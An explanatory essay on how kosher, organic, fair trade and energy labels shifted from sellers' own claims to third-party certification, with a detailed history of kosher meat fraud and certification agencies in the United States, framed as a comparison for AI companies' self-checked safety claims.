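# How self-declared product labels became third-party certification: kosher, organic, fair trade and energy labels, and what they imply for AI safety claims

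## What a product label claims and who can check it

A product label is a seller's statement to a buyer about the goods. Buyers can check some of it in the shop, such as the size of the can. They take other claims on trust, such as that the meat is kosher (fit to eat under Jewish religious law), that the wheat was grown organically, that the coffee grower got a fair deal, or that the refrigerator saves electricity. In these four trades, sellers at first largely vouched for themselves, but outside bodies later began to inspect the goods, or the work behind them, and to license a symbol for the package. This is called third-party certification, in which a body that neither makes nor buys the product declares in writing that it meets a stated standard. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014) cites a 2001 US Commerce Department directory that lists 180 private American organizations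 certifying more than 850 types of product.

AI companies make similar claims, such as that a system is safe enough to release, and in 2026 they still do most of the checking themselves. The older trades have a long record of what happens when sellers check their own claims, and of how far outside inspection helps.

### Qualities a buyer can and cannot judge

Economists sort a product's qualities by when, if ever, the buyer can judge them. Shoppers can see the price and size of a can of tuna before they pay, so these are search attributes. They learn the taste only by eating the tuna, which makes taste an experience attribute. Whether the boat that caught the fish also killed dolphins is a credence attribute, one that buyers cannot verify even after using the product. The tuna example comes from *Economics of Food Labeling*, a study for the US Department of Agriculture by Golan, Kuchler and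 Mitchell. Phillip Nelson distinguished search from experience attributes in 1970, and Darby and Karni added credence attributes in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973).

Buyers could often check a claim themselves, but it would take too much time or money. The owner of a dishwasher could buy a power meter and log every wash for a year, but hardly anyone does, so in practice its energy use is a credence attribute. A laboratory can measure it by testing the machine. An organic label on wheat is harder to check because it concerns what a farmer did in a field months earlier, and falsely labeled wheat may look and taste the same as organic wheat. Somebody has to visit the farm or go through its records.

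Sellers are tempted to make false claims about credence attributes because buyers never find out. Shoppers can spot a false size before they buy, and they stop buying a brand that tastes bad. But shoppers who pay extra for dolphin-safe tuna and get the other kind can't tell the difference, so they buy it again.

Markets expose some hidden qualities on their own. Golan and colleagues imagine a sealed box labeled "at least three oranges". A sensible buyer assumes it holds exactly three, since a seller with four would have advertised four. By the same logic, once one brand advertises low fat, shoppers grow suspicious of brands that don't. This works only if printed claims are true. A seller who can write "four" on a box of three without consequence has no reason to keep quiet. Warranties have a similar limit. They help when a hidden fault eventually shows, as when a badly built car breaks down,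 but a buyer can't discover by eating a can of tuna whether dolphins were killed to catch it.

Widespread deception also hurts honest sellers. Golan and colleagues point out that it makes consumers doubt true claims along with false ones, and the honest seller has usually spent more to make the claim true. In *Private Third-Party Verification of Product Claims*, Lytton (2023) argues that certification arose from this problem because reputable sellers brought in outsiders to set themselves apart from the rest.

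### Who does the checking

The standard vocabulary for checks on products comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). It classifies checks by who performs them.

- A first-party check is the work of whoever makes or supplies the product. Consultants count as first party too, if they act for the supplier and under its control. A supplier's formal statement that its product meets the requirements is a declaration.
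- A second-party check is the work of someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a supermarket that audits a factory before it places an order.
- A third-party check is the work of someone independent of the supplier who has no user's interest either. Only a third party's statement counts as certification.

Regulators are hard to classify. ISO/IEC classes government agencies that enforce consumer protection law as second parties, because they represent the product's users. Everyday usage is looser. For example, *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes government meat inspection as a certification program.

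Most self-declared claims on packages are looser than a formal declaration. The seller prints them, and nobody else checks them before the buyer relies on them.

### A dishwasher from standard to mark

ENERGY STAR, the US Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary label for efficient products, has all the parts of a certification system, and a single dishwasher can illustrate them.

Certification starts with a standard, the written rules that a product or process must meet. The EPA, for example, writes the energy requirements for dishwashers. Certification doesn't cover anything the standard leaves out. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but omits the heating element is no basis for confidence in the pot.

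The manufacturer then has the dishwasher tested in a laboratory that the EPA recognizes. According to ENERGY STAR's *Laboratory Resources*, this can be the manufacturer's own laboratory if the tests are witnessed or supervised by a certifier, the body that reviews the evidence and grants or refuses the certificate. A certified product may therefore have been tested only on its maker's premises. The certifier confirms where the results came from, compares them with the standard and reports the qualifying model to the EPA. According to ENERGY STAR's *Third-Party Certification*, the dishwasher may carry the label only after these steps. A company that uses the label without this review has to remove it and take other corrective steps.

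Accreditation is a higher body's finding that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. Under ENERGY STAR's *Certification Body Resources*, the EPA recognizes a certifier only if it is accredited to ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, by an accreditor that belongs to an international mutual recognition agreement. The chain of checks ends in a first-party claim. Carnahan and Phelps explain that accreditors themselves declare that they meet the standard for accreditors, with peer assessment as an additional safeguard.

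The certification mark comes last. It is a legally protected symbol that only products meeting its owner's standard may carry. The US trademark office's guide *Certification mark applications* gives the example of an LG dishwasher with two marks. The LG trademark identifies the brand, and the ENERGY STAR mark shows that the dishwasher met the EPA's efficiency standard. LG uses the ENERGY STAR mark, but the EPA owns it. Trademark lawyers therefore call the EPA the certifying organization, although a separate body reviewed the test results.

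American law treats certification marks differently from ordinary trademarks. A brand owner may refuse to license its trademark to anyone, but the owner of a certification mark may not turn away a producer who meets the standard. It also may not make or market the certified goods itself, because it might judge its rivals unfairly. Under the U.S. Code, the registration can be canceled if the owner breaks either rule, loses control over the use of the mark, or lets others use it for any purpose other than certifying.

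The legal scholar Jeanne Fromer argues in *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)* (2017) that the rules for certification marks are weaker than they look. Applicants must file a copy of their standards, but she argues that the law lets those standards stay vague and lets owners redefine them without oversight, so a certifier can exclude a business that seems to qualify. Buyers may also read more into a mark than it certifies. In Fromer's example, the Good Housekeeping seal shows that a product performs as intended, but a shopper could easily take it for a general recommendation. She also describes a "Made in USA" mark whose owner granted it without checking where the goods came from. A registered mark has an owner, but registration doesn't prove that anyone has inspected the product.

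### When cheating pays

A seller tempted to lie about a credence attribute faces a fairly simple calculation. Leaving conscience aside, cheating pays when

**cost saved > chance of being caught × loss if caught**

The loss from getting caught includes fines, legal costs and lost customers. Multiplying it by the chance of detection gives the expected loss, which is the average loss per false claim over many such claims.

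Suppose, with invented numbers, that a butcher sells 10,000 pounds of meat a year under a label that buyers cannot verify. Meat that doesn't meet the label's standard is 10 cents a pound cheaper, so cheating saves $1,000 a year, but getting caught would cost the butcher $20,000. If the chance of getting caught in a year is 1%, the expected loss is $200, and the butcher comes out $800 ahead by cheating. At 10%, the expected loss is $2,000, so cheating loses $1,000 overall. The butcher breaks even at 5%.

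| Invented case | Cost saved | Chance of being caught | Expected loss | Result of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pounds a year | $1,000 | 1% | $200 | $800 gain |
| 10,000 pounds a year | $1,000 | 10% | $2,000 | $1,000 loss |
| 100,000 pounds a year | $10,000 | 10% | $2,000 | $8,000 gain |

The last row shows that a penalty large enough to deter a small shop may not deter a large one. With ten times the volume and the same $20,000 at stake, cheating would be profitable unless the chance of detection exceeded 50%.

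The formula shows when cheating is tempting, but it doesn't predict behavior, because many sellers would not cheat whatever the odds of being caught, and others misjudge those odds badly. Low odds do occur in real trades. In the 1930s, New York City had 16 kosher inspectors for some 18,000 food establishments, according to Jewish Review of Books' *Chopped Herring and the Making of the American Kosher Certification System*.

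### What a certifier changes

Certification can affect every term, most obviously the chance of being caught, because an inspector who visits the shop or a laboratory that retests certified models can find things that customers cannot.

Certification can also raise what a seller loses by making a false claim. If a certifier withdraws its certificate, the seller loses the price premium, the extra price a labeled product earns, on everything it offers under that label. A certifier that owns its mark can also use trademark law, in addition to any fines. The US Department of Agriculture can impose fines of several thousand dollars for each knowing violation, and because it has registered its organic seal as a trademark, customs officers can also detain or reject imports that use the seal fraudulently, as the University of Maryland explains.

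The cost saved is the least obvious of the three. If the certifier demands invoices for 10,000 pounds of the proper meat, the butcher has to forge them or find a supplier who will, which reduces the $1,000 saved. But a trusted mark tends to earn a higher premium, which gives sellers more reason to fake it, especially those who never applied for a certificate.

Certification also adds a new party to the transaction, an inspector who may take bribes, be careless, or accept forged invoices in good faith. In the earlier example where the butcher has a 10% chance of being caught, if a bribe to the inspector lowers that chance to 1%, cheating leaves the butcher better off than honest trading as long as the bribe is under $800. This generously assumes that the bribe itself carries no risk.

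Lytton recounts how a private auditing firm rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. Federal inspectors later found dead rodents and holes in the roof at its plants. Lytton partly blames competition, because certifiers may lower their standards to win clients. A congressional panel made a similar complaint about the agencies that gave favorable ratings to worthless mortgage securities before the financial crisis. The underlying problem is that the seller commonly pays the certifier. Researchers have since tested this arrangement in experiments on auditors' pay.

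A certifier can guard against some of this. Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical goods and building materials for American fire insurers in 1895, was funded entirely by manufacturers' fees from 1916. By Lytton's account, it charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed, rotated field inspectors between routes in its larger regions, and forbade staff to accept gifts from clients. Outside councils, whose members had no commercial interest in the products, had to approve its test results. Lytton gives the company as one of two examples of reliable private certification, and says that two examples do not show private certification to be better than government regulation in general.

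### Self-declaration with the law behind it

The formula does not require a certifier. A legislature can raise the loss by setting heavy penalties for false labels, and a regulator can raise the chance of detection through market surveillance, buying or sampling products already on sale and testing whether their labels are true. In the butcher's case, a $20,000 loss deters cheating once surveillance catches more than one cheat in 20 each year. If the chance of detection stays at 1%, the loss must exceed $100,000.

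Self-declaration on these terms is an alternative to certification, and often a cheaper one, because honest sellers do not have to pay for a review before they can sell. Carnahan and Phelps write that it is usual where a product that fails the standard does little harm, where suitable penalties exist, or where bad products can be taken off the market. Regulators can also combine the two. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent testing of children's products and backs it with civil and criminal penalties, market surveillance and recalls.

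Regulators can check some claims more easily than others. A regulator can buy a dishwasher and measure what it uses. Buying meat may reveal very little about how a farmer raised the animal, so checking that claim takes staff and access to the farm or its paperwork. *Beyond Nutrition and Organic Labels* (Kuchler, Greene and colleagues, 2017) compared several American food labels and found an active enforcement program behind the organic seal but limited resources for policing claims about how farmers raise animals. The government approved "raised without antibiotics" claims on meat, but each company defined the phrase for itself, and violations were punished mostly because private organizations went to court.

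## Kosher meat in America before 1940

Kosher meat is the oldest of the four cases. For centuries, Jewish communities in Europe decided who could slaughter animals and sell the meat. That control collapsed in the United States during the nineteenth century, and sellers' own claims replaced it, often backed by a rabbi whom the seller paid.

### What the buyer cannot see

Kosher meat must come from a permitted species, such as cattle, sheep or chickens. A trained slaughterer, called a *shochet*, must kill the animal with a smooth cut across the throat, using a blade without nicks. A pause in the stroke or too much pressure makes the meat *treyf*, or non-kosher. The shochet then checks the carcass for signs of serious illness, which in cattle usually means examining the lungs. Butchers then cut out certain fats and blood vessels and draw out the remaining blood, normally by soaking and salting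 the meat.

Lytton (2013) points out in *Kosher* that mistakes at any of these stages leave no visible trace. The extra labor also makes kosher meat more expensive, which tempts butchers to pass off ordinary beef as kosher. Non-kosher meat is always close at hand because some carcasses fail the inspection, and the hindquarters contain so many forbidden parts that slaughterhouses usually sell them to the general market.

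### The community's slaughterer

In the ancient world, the same man slaughtered the animal, inspected it and sold the meat. Rabbis claimed the right to examine his knife and banned cheats from the trade. Medieval rabbis ruled that a slaughterer could not have a financial interest in selling the meat.

The *kehillah*, the council that governed a Jewish community with the backing of the civil authorities, could enforce this rule by fining offenders or expelling them from the community. It also employed the shochet, so meat dealers paid the council for his work. In many places he earned the same whether he passed an animal or rejected it, and he kept his post for life unless someone proved him incompetent or dishonest. Some councils required two slaughterers for cattle, so that one could check the other's knife. Officials marked the meat with lead seals stamped with the word "kosher" and the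 date of slaughter.

The councils taxed kosher meat, and Lytton describes some that misused the money, as well as tax collectors who bribed the police to let them overcharge. But everyone in town knew the butcher, and if he was dishonest, he would find it hard to start over in another community.

### How control collapsed in New York

New York's first congregation, Shearith Israel, copied much of this. It paid a salaried shochet, supplied his lead seals and approved the butchers who sold his meat. Until 1825 it was the only congregation in the city.

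In 1813 the trustees of New York's Congregation Shearith Israel refused to reappoint Jacob Abrahams, their shochet (ritual slaughterer) of ten years, after many complaints. Abrahams went on slaughtering privately, and butchers without the congregation's approval advertised his meat as kosher. The trustees persuaded the city's Common Council to pass an ordinance giving the congregation the exclusive right to seal and sell kosher meat. Abrahams's allies argued that this violated his and his customers' religious liberty, and the council repealed the ordinance.

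Lytton sees the affair as a serious blow to communal regulation. Sigman (2004), in *Kosher Without Law*, is less sympathetic to the congregation and thinks the ordinance protected a monopoly more than it protected consumers. Both could be right, since an exclusive right to certify also shuts out competitors.

After the repeal, any shochet could work for any slaughterhouse that would pay him. By the middle of the century, most Jews in New York bought from butchers who used these independent slaughterers. Synagogues could no longer threaten offenders with expulsion, because a member who left one could join another or found a new one. The city had more than twenty synagogues by 1855, and synagogue control over slaughter had collapsed by 1875. By 1915, the Lower East Side alone had more than four hundred synagogues.

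Shoppers had to rely on signs and certificates. According to Jewish Action's *Even The Stones Are Treif*, a certificate in a shop window might name an unqualified rabbi or no rabbi at all. William Weiss, who chaired a city committee on kosher food, complained that rabbis sold certificates without further supervision. Where supervision existed, he said in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Kashruth Rule Chaotic, Parley Told by Weiss*, the employer usually paid the supervisor directly.

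### Attempts to restore central control

The most ambitious early attempt began in 1887, when eighteen congregations pledged money for a chief rabbi. They hired Jacob Joseph, a respected preacher and religious judge from Vilna. To avoid a conflict of interest, they planned to pay him a salary from their association and bar him from taking fees from anyone he supervised.

Chief Rabbi Joseph wanted the association to pay for supervision, as the kehillah (the organized Jewish community) had in Europe. The trustees insisted on charging one cent for the seal on each chicken. Critics compared the fee to a hated Russian tax on kosher meat, and angry butchers turned to three rival rabbis, who set up their own court and warned the public against poultry Joseph had certified. Other rabbis adopted his title, including one self-appointed "Chief Rabbi of America."

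Joseph stopped charging butchers in 1889, but the association could not cover its costs. It eventually got a group of butchers to agree to pay $2,500 a year toward his salary and another $2,500 for each of his overseers. The chief rabbi now depended on money from the people he was supposed to check. In 1895 those butchers found cheaper supervision from his rivals and stopped paying.

The Kehillah, a New York organization founded in 1909, ran into similar trouble. It asked the large slaughterhouses for $25,000 to pay overseers and received a small fraction of it. Most of the 128 butchers who accepted its supervision never paid their monthly fees. Customers put little pressure on the butchers. In the 1860s, when an earlier alliance of synagogues tried a common seal, a Jewish newspaper reported that many people bought meat without looking for it.

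### Price-fixing and the murder of Bernard Baff

Cartels also ran parts of the trade. In 1906, New York poultry distributors formed the Live Poultry Commission Merchants' Protective Association, which fixed wholesale prices and forced retailers to buy from its members. Danovich's *Bernard Baff and the Kosher Killers* describes weekly meetings to set the price of kosher chicken. Newcomers were offered cash to find other work, and those who refused risked having their horses poisoned.

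Bernard Baff, a poultry retailer, testified against the association, and according to Lytton, a court convicted thirteen of its members in 1911. Baff's enemies poisoned his horse and chickens and bombed his summer cottage and one of his stores. On November 24, 1914, gunmen shot him dead at the West Washington Market in Manhattan. Four days later, the newspaper report *Twenty-Five Men Suspicioned* stated that the police were promising arrests within 24 hours.

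Suspicion had centered on the distributors, and it took several years to establish that about a hundred of Baff's fellow retailers had paid for the killing. Baff bought directly from farmers, ran his own trucks and slaughtering operations, and undersold the other retailers. According to Executed Today's *1919* (2015), the case nearly ended in three executions, but only two men served prison terms, both modest.

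The murder was about prices, not false labels. But the same trade associations could also corrupt supervision. In 1916 it emerged that the Kehillah had been a partner in another poultry association, whose managing director pleaded guilty in an antitrust case. The district attorney concluded that the association had duped the Kehillah to look respectable, but the affair still damaged the Kehillah's credibility.

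### How much of the meat was false?

In 1925, New York City's Commissioner of Markets estimated that 40% of the meat sold as kosher in the city was not kosher. Estimates from industry associations and consumer groups ranged from 50 to 65%, according to Jewish Standard's *And the mystery rabbi is*.

These figures are best read as estimates rather than measurements. Lytton does not explain how the commissioner arrived at his estimate, and inspectors could not have reached it by looking at meat in shops. The commissioner's department enforced the kosher law, so he was well placed to know the trade, but he may also have had an interest in showing how much work remained.

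The 65% figure is weaker still. It appears to come from the president of a kosher butchers' association, who said in 1910 that 65% of the butchers advertising kosher meat sold non-kosher meat. That is a share of butchers, so a shop that occasionally sold non-kosher meat counted as much as one that sold nothing else. Trade associations also existed to protect their members from cheaper rivals, so they had a reason to accuse those rivals of cheating.

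In 1915, an estimated 1,200 of the 6,000 butchers who advertised kosher meat sold only treyf, and another 3,600 sold both kosher and treyf meat. The fraud rate therefore depends on what is counted. Outright impostors made up 20% of the trade, but 80% of shops sold some treyf, much of it perhaps honestly described. Fraud was clearly common, but the 40% figure is an informed guess.

### New York's kosher law

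The Kehillah and the Orthodox Union, a federation of synagogues that later became a leading certifier, lobbied for a criminal law, which New York passed in 1915. The law, as quoted in a later ruling by Laughlin, an appeals judge, made it a misdemeanor to sell meat falsely represented as kosher "with intent to defraud". Meat counted as kosher if it met "the orthodox Hebrew religious requirements". In April and May 1916, city authorities caught 57 butchers selling non-kosher meat, fewer than 1% of those who advertised kosher meat.

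Proof was difficult even when inspectors had the meat in front of them. In *People v. Atlas* (1918), the meat carried a genuine kosher tag but also a cross cut into the flesh, which an expert said marked it as treyf (not kosher). New York's Appellate Division upheld the conviction, though a dissenting judge thought this evidence too weak and the statute too vague to enforce. The New York Court of Appeals affirmed the conviction in 1921 without an opinion.

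Shop signs could also mislead customers. In *People v. Goldberger* (1916), one judge on New York's Court of Special Sessions reasoned that a "kosher meat" sign did not promise that the shop sold only kosher meat. A 1922 law required shops that sold both kosher and non-kosher meat to label each in letters four inches high. Some butchers tried to get around the rules. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Ask Special U.S. Assistant District Attorneys for Kosher Law Enforcement* describes the arrest of Oscar Glassberg, whose window read "Bosher Bosher" ("meat, meat") in Hebrew letters. From a distance, it was easy to mistake for "Bosher Kosher" ("kosher meat").

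Meat companies challenged the 1922 law in the federal courts. They argued that nobody could say with certainty what was kosher, so an honest seller risked prosecution whenever a judge or jury disagreed with him. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in January 1925, holding that "kosher" had a clear enough meaning in the trade and that sellers only had to use their judgment in good faith.

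That reasoning saved the law, but it also shows how little the law demanded. A butcher who sincerely but wrongly trusted his supplier committed no crime, and he needed no one's approval to put up a kosher sign. New York punished sellers for knowingly false claims but did not introduce certification. A federal appeals court struck down the law in 2002 for violating the Establishment Clause.

### Sixteen inspectors

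In the late 1930s, six city inspectors and ten state inspectors covered New York City's roughly 18,000 kosher establishments, or 1,125 each. At five visits a day, an inspector would need 225 working days to see them all, which allows about one visit a year to each establishment. This is an overestimate, since the state inspectors also covered the rest of New York State. Weiss counted only about 10,000 manufacturers and dealers, which would still allow just two visits a year.

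City inspectors could not tell from visiting a shop how an animal had died, and many knew little about the religious rules. Investigations in the late 1920s and early 1930s found that some inspectors demanded bribes from butchers.

The state's enforcement bureau reported 425 arrests between 1934 and 1939, and 75% of them led to convictions, or about 53 a year. If two in five of the city's establishments cheated, and only those establishments were convicted, a cheat's chance of conviction by the bureau was about 0.7% a year. A $500 fine would then have meant an expected loss of less than $4 a year. The city also brought its own cases, and the bureau published the names of convicted dealers, which may have hurt them more than the fine.

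Catching a large firm took much more effort. One night in 1933, city and federal officials and two Orthodox rabbis followed a delivery truck belonging to Jacob Branfman & Son, a leading kosher delicatessen manufacturer. An oilcloth flap on the truck hid the company's name. They raided the factory and found the company's secretary receiving thirteen barrels of non-kosher brisket. A court convicted him and the company of fraud. According to one account, the rabbis who supervised the factory had been complicit for years.

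### The Kashruth Association

Members of a mayor's committee founded the Kashruth Association in 1932 to put rabbis across the city under one authority. Rivalries kept it from doing much until 1934, when Judge Otto Rosalsky mediated a dispute between poultry dealers and the slaughterers' union. He ruled that the dealers should accept the association's supervision and pay one cent a bird for it.

The dealers refused and found three other rabbis. The association declared that all poultry without its seal was forbidden, but the union ignored the ban and seven hundred Bronx butchers refused to handle sealed chickens. Rosalsky then won over the union by getting the association to promise to support the union's future demands, and the threat of a strike forced the dealers to give in. In 1935 the association reported 175 rabbis and 221 overseers at 140 poultry markets, nearly three people per market.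 Its seal was on 80% of the poultry sold as kosher in the city.

State inspectors later arrested a dealer named Joseph Gordon for selling a chicken as kosher without the seal. He was convicted, but the New York Appellate Division overturned the verdict in *People v. Gordon* (1940). Lytton explains that the prosecution had not shown that the association had legal authority to declare unsealed poultry non-kosher. Dealers and butchers also told customers that the seals were a money-making scheme for the rabbis. By 1940 only about 8% of the poultry sold as kosher in New York City carried a seal.

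## Kosher certification agencies since the 1920s

While New York's rabbis and poultry dealers fought over seals on chickens, certification of canned food developed with less conflict. In 1923, according to the Jewish Book Council, the Orthodox Union (OU) created a symbol, a U inside an O, for Heinz's vegetarian baked beans. Other food companies printed a letter K. Shoppers could not tell from a K which rabbi had approved the food, and in many cases no rabbi had. The OU symbol belonged to one organization, so shoppers knew who was responsible for the certification.

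Abraham Goldstein, the OU's chemical expert, led the program in the 1920s. Leaders of the Union of Orthodox Rabbis thought his reliance on science undermined their authority, and in 1935 he set up his own Organized Kashrus (OK) Laboratory. According to Taste, the laboratory tested foods for certification, and Goldstein answered readers' questions in its quarterly *Kosher Food Guide*. The OK became one of the OU's main rivals, along with two later agencies, Kof-K and Star-K.

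### Rosenberg's pitch

The OU's program was still small in 1945, when 40 supervisors certified 184 products for 37 companies. Rabbi Alexander Rosenberg took it over in 1950. By 1970 the program had more than 750 supervisors and certified over 2,500 products for 475 companies.

Rosenberg pitched certification to food executives as marketing. He told them that few people kept kosher, but that those who did lived disproportionately in big cities such as New York, Chicago and Los Angeles. A brand that sold better there would get a better place on supermarket shelves, where every shopper would see it. According to Jewish Action's *The Guru of Kashrut*, sales of Duncan Hines cake mix among ordinary shoppers rose more than 40% in the two months after the OU certified it.

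That figure comes from a marketing manager's recollection, and other estimates come from similar sources. Menachem Lubinsky, who runs a kosher marketing firm, attributes 2 to 20% of a typical product's sales to certification. Dannon's marketing director credited the OU symbol with $2.2 million in extra yogurt sales over two months. None of these claims includes a comparison with a similar brand that stayed uncertified, so the true effect could be much smaller, though hundreds of companies kept paying for certification.

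Rosenberg also changed how rabbis were paid. Rabbis had often certified products to supplement small synagogue salaries, and the manufacturer paid them directly. Under Rosenberg, the manufacturer paid the OU, and the OU paid its rabbis a fixed salary, so they could reject a product without losing income. He forbade them to accept gifts.

The OU itself still depended on clients' fees, but with 475 clients it could afford to lose one. Rosenberg thought it had more to gain from a reputation for strictness than from pleasing any one company. Chief Rabbi Joseph had not been free to displease his funders in the 1890s, when a single group of butchers paid most of his costs.

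### Factories and butchers

Lytton argues that the agencies succeeded partly because packaged food is cheap to inspect. Kosher meat needs a trained slaughterer, a rabbi on site, and supervision from slaughter to sale. A cannery can fill hundreds of thousands of cans with one thorough inspection and follow-up visits that range from weekly to yearly.

The table illustrates the difference with rough numbers. MSFA, a kosher certifier, advertises a flat fee of $2,900 for plants in the continental United States outside the Boston area, where its rate is lower. The table divides that fee by three levels of output and, for comparison, includes a hypothetical butcher who sells 100,000 pounds of meat a year and needs a full-time supervisor at $40,000.

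| Business | Yearly cost of supervision | Yearly output | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small food maker | $2,900 | 10,000 packages | 29 cents |
| Medium factory | $2,900 | 1 million packages | 0.29 cents |
| Large factory | $2,900 | 50 million packages | 0.006 cents |
| Butcher (invented) | $40,000 | 100,000 pounds | 40 cents |

A large factory would probably pay more than $2,900, since OU Kosher's *Kosher Certification Cost And Procedures* links the fee to travel distance, the number of visits, the complexity of the plant and the number of products. But even at ten times that price, it would pay about six hundredths of a cent per package.

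The ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, cites an even lower figure in its rebuttal of a hoax about a secret "kosher tax" on food. It quotes a 1975 *New York Times* report that certification cost Birds Eye 6.5 millionths of a cent per item. At that rate, certifying a billion packages would cost $65, so the figure is probably garbled. If the unit should have been millionths of a dollar, the total would be a more believable $6,500.

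Low inspection costs also make fraud less tempting. Unlike kosher meat, kosher cake mix costs no more than the ordinary kind, so a manufacturer can't charge extra by falsely labeling it kosher. Lytton's argument is weaker where a manufacturer could save money by switching to a cheaper non-kosher ingredient. Factory production also creates more opportunities for honest mistakes, because recipes are long and suppliers change.

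*Final report for FNE15-827*, written for the farm research program SARE, describes how Robariah Farms in western Massachusetts measured the cost of kosher chicken processing in 2015 and 2016. The farm hired a certification agency and processed six batches at a small local plant, with between 18 and 145 kosher birds in each. Kosher processing cost nearly three times as much per bird as ordinary processing at the same plant. The agency charged a flat fee, so the cost per bird fell as the batches grew. Kosher processing at the small plant cost about 30% more per bird than at large industrial kosher plants.

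Inspection was only part of the expense, however. Kosher rules forbid scalding a chicken to loosen its feathers, so workers had to finish the plucking by hand, which slowed production regardless of what the rabbis were paid.

### From application to certificate

A company that wants the OU symbol starts by listing its ingredients, their suppliers and the products it wants certified. A rabbi at headquarters manages the file. According to OU Kosher, a specialist department reviews the ingredients using a database of more than a million ingredients. An ingredient usually needs its own kosher certificate, and the OU does not accept certificates from every agency.

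A flavoring may have 30 components, some of which are flavorings with components of their own, so checking one flavoring can require research into more than a hundred ingredients. The staff also look for omissions. If a yogurt recipe lists neither carrageenan nor gelatin, which is usually not kosher, they suspect that the company left something out.

A rabbi who knows the type of factory then visits, at the company's expense, and reports to headquarters. The rabbi has to inspect machinery as well as ingredients, because equipment that has processed non-kosher food can make other food non-kosher. A plant that handles both kosher and non-kosher food may have to separate its production lines or ritually clean the equipment between runs.

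If the OU approves, it draws up a contract with two lists. According to OU Kosher's *Steps for Kosher Certification*, Schedule A names the ingredients the plant may use, and Schedule B names the products that may carry the symbol and shows whether their labels must add a D for dairy or a P for Passover. Food with neither milk nor meat, called *pareve*, carries the plain symbol. The Orthodox Union's *Application for Kosher Certification* also lists a second plant inspection before the certificate is issued.

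A local rabbi then visits at intervals and checks the plant against the contract. A supplier's name alone does not identify an ingredient. The Orthodox Union asks inspectors, in its newsletter for them, *The Daf HaKashrus* (2011), to record the full name, source, kosher symbol, product code and lot number of anything new.

A company that breaks the rules can lose the right to use the symbol, which the OU owns as a registered mark. New York's prosecutors had to prove intent to defraud, but an agency can refuse to certify without such proof. Agencies also order recalls and publish alerts about mislabeled products, usually several a month.

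Inspectors sometimes catch cheats through local knowledge. In The Forward's *Passover Kosher Meat Scandal in Los Angeles Latest in String of Mishaps*, the president of Star-K describes a caterer who tried to serve non-kosher turkey. The supervising rabbi remembered that the area's kosher butchers did not kill turkeys that large. When the agency asked for the invoices, someone had torn off the part that should have shown the supplier's name.

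### Monsey and Los Angeles

As Lytton's cost argument predicts, several of the worst recent frauds involved meat. The Forward recounts that a Brooklyn company, Rachleff Kosher Provisions, sold thousands of pounds of non-kosher brisket and tongue, and that a court ordered it to pay over $1 million in 1986. Twenty years later, residents of Monsey, a largely Orthodox community in New York State, learned that Shevach Meats had knowingly sold them non-kosher food.

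After the deception in Monsey, some local rabbis told their followers to make their kitchens kosher again by boiling pots, passing utensils through a flame and throwing out whatever they could not purify. One resident recalled that many people had considered the shop the most reliable place to buy chicken. Caterers bought there too.

The best-documented case is Doheny Glatt Kosher Meat Market, one of the largest kosher meat distributors in Los Angeles. *Glatt* is a stricter grade of kosher. The Rabbinical Council of California (RCC), which certified about 100 food businesses in the city, kept a supervisor at Doheny who was supposed to stay on the premises at all times.

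The Forward's *How Kosher Meat Scandal Exploded in Los Angeles* reports that a private investigator filmed Mike Engelman, the owner of a kosher meat shop, loading his SUV from a van in a McDonald's parking lot at 6:10 a.m. on March 7, 2013. About an hour later, the SUV was behind the shop. The kosher supervisor had unlocked the doors ten minutes earlier and was out of sight. Engelman signaled, and an employee wheeled in eight boxes containing hundreds of pounds of meat or poultry.

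RCC rabbis watched the film on March 24, the day before Passover, and withdrew the certificate that afternoon. Engelman admitted bringing in unsupervised boxes but denied ever selling non-kosher meat. A senior rabbi in New York ruled that customers could eat the meat they had already bought, because most of the shop's meat was kosher.

The investigator, Eric Agaki, had worked without the RCC's knowledge. He told the Jewish Journal (*Doheny Kosher scandal*, 2013) that he had spent about 150 unpaid hours on the case, worth $18,750 at his usual rate. He said that Doheny refilled empty boxes from a glatt producer and resealed them with counterfeit tape and labels. He had also obtained about 5,000 of the labels and the plates used to print them.

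Daryl Schwartz, a former competitor of Doheny, said he had reported the empty boxes and false labels to the RCC repeatedly from 2010 on, and that an RCC rabbi always promised to look into it. The RCC said it had investigated every complaint and found no evidence of wrongdoing. Both accounts could be accurate, because an agency that asks questions at a shop learns less than someone who watches its deliveries at dawn for months, and a complaint from a rival is easy to dismiss.

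In an earlier Los Angeles case, in 1990, a supervisor found an empty box from a non-kosher poultry supplier in the dumpster at Emes Kosher Meat Products, and the RCC withdrew the shop's certificate. At Doheny, the RCC had paid for the most expensive kind of inspection, a supervisor on site all day, but the owner got around it by waiting for him to leave.

### Lytton's five conditions

Lytton explains the reliability of modern kosher certification by five features of its market:

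- Consumers want certified food, so companies will pay for inspection.
- Agencies compete on their reputation for reliability.
- Agencies depend on one another's work, because one agency's certified vanilla goes into another's certified ice cream.
- A few large agencies dominate, which makes common standards easier to agree on.
- A core of strict consumers watches for mistakes.

Lytton also points to a shared sense of religious duty, since many observant Jews consider it a serious sin to cause another Jew to eat non-kosher food. His account relies heavily on what agencies and their staff report about themselves, but past scandals provide a partial test of it.

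Demand for kosher food is strong, but demand alone does not give companies a reason to prefer real certification to a cheap imitation. In an essay for the Cato Institute, Lytton puts the American market at more than 12 million people who buy kosher food because it is kosher, from over 10,000 companies. Demand was also strong in New York in 1915, and thousands of butchers met it with false signs.

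Competition on reputation had visible effects after Doheny. *Scandal and Self-Correction in Kosher Food* reports that several restaurants left the RCC for a rival agency, Kehilla Kosher. The RCC then brought in the OU, which audited its supervision at three restaurants for free. But competition also gave Doheny a possible way out, because two other rabbis offered to certify the shop after the RCC dropped it. Similarly, Chief Rabbi Joseph's butchers had left him for cheaper rivals. Competition encourages strictness only if shoppers know which agency is behind a certificate and care about the difference.

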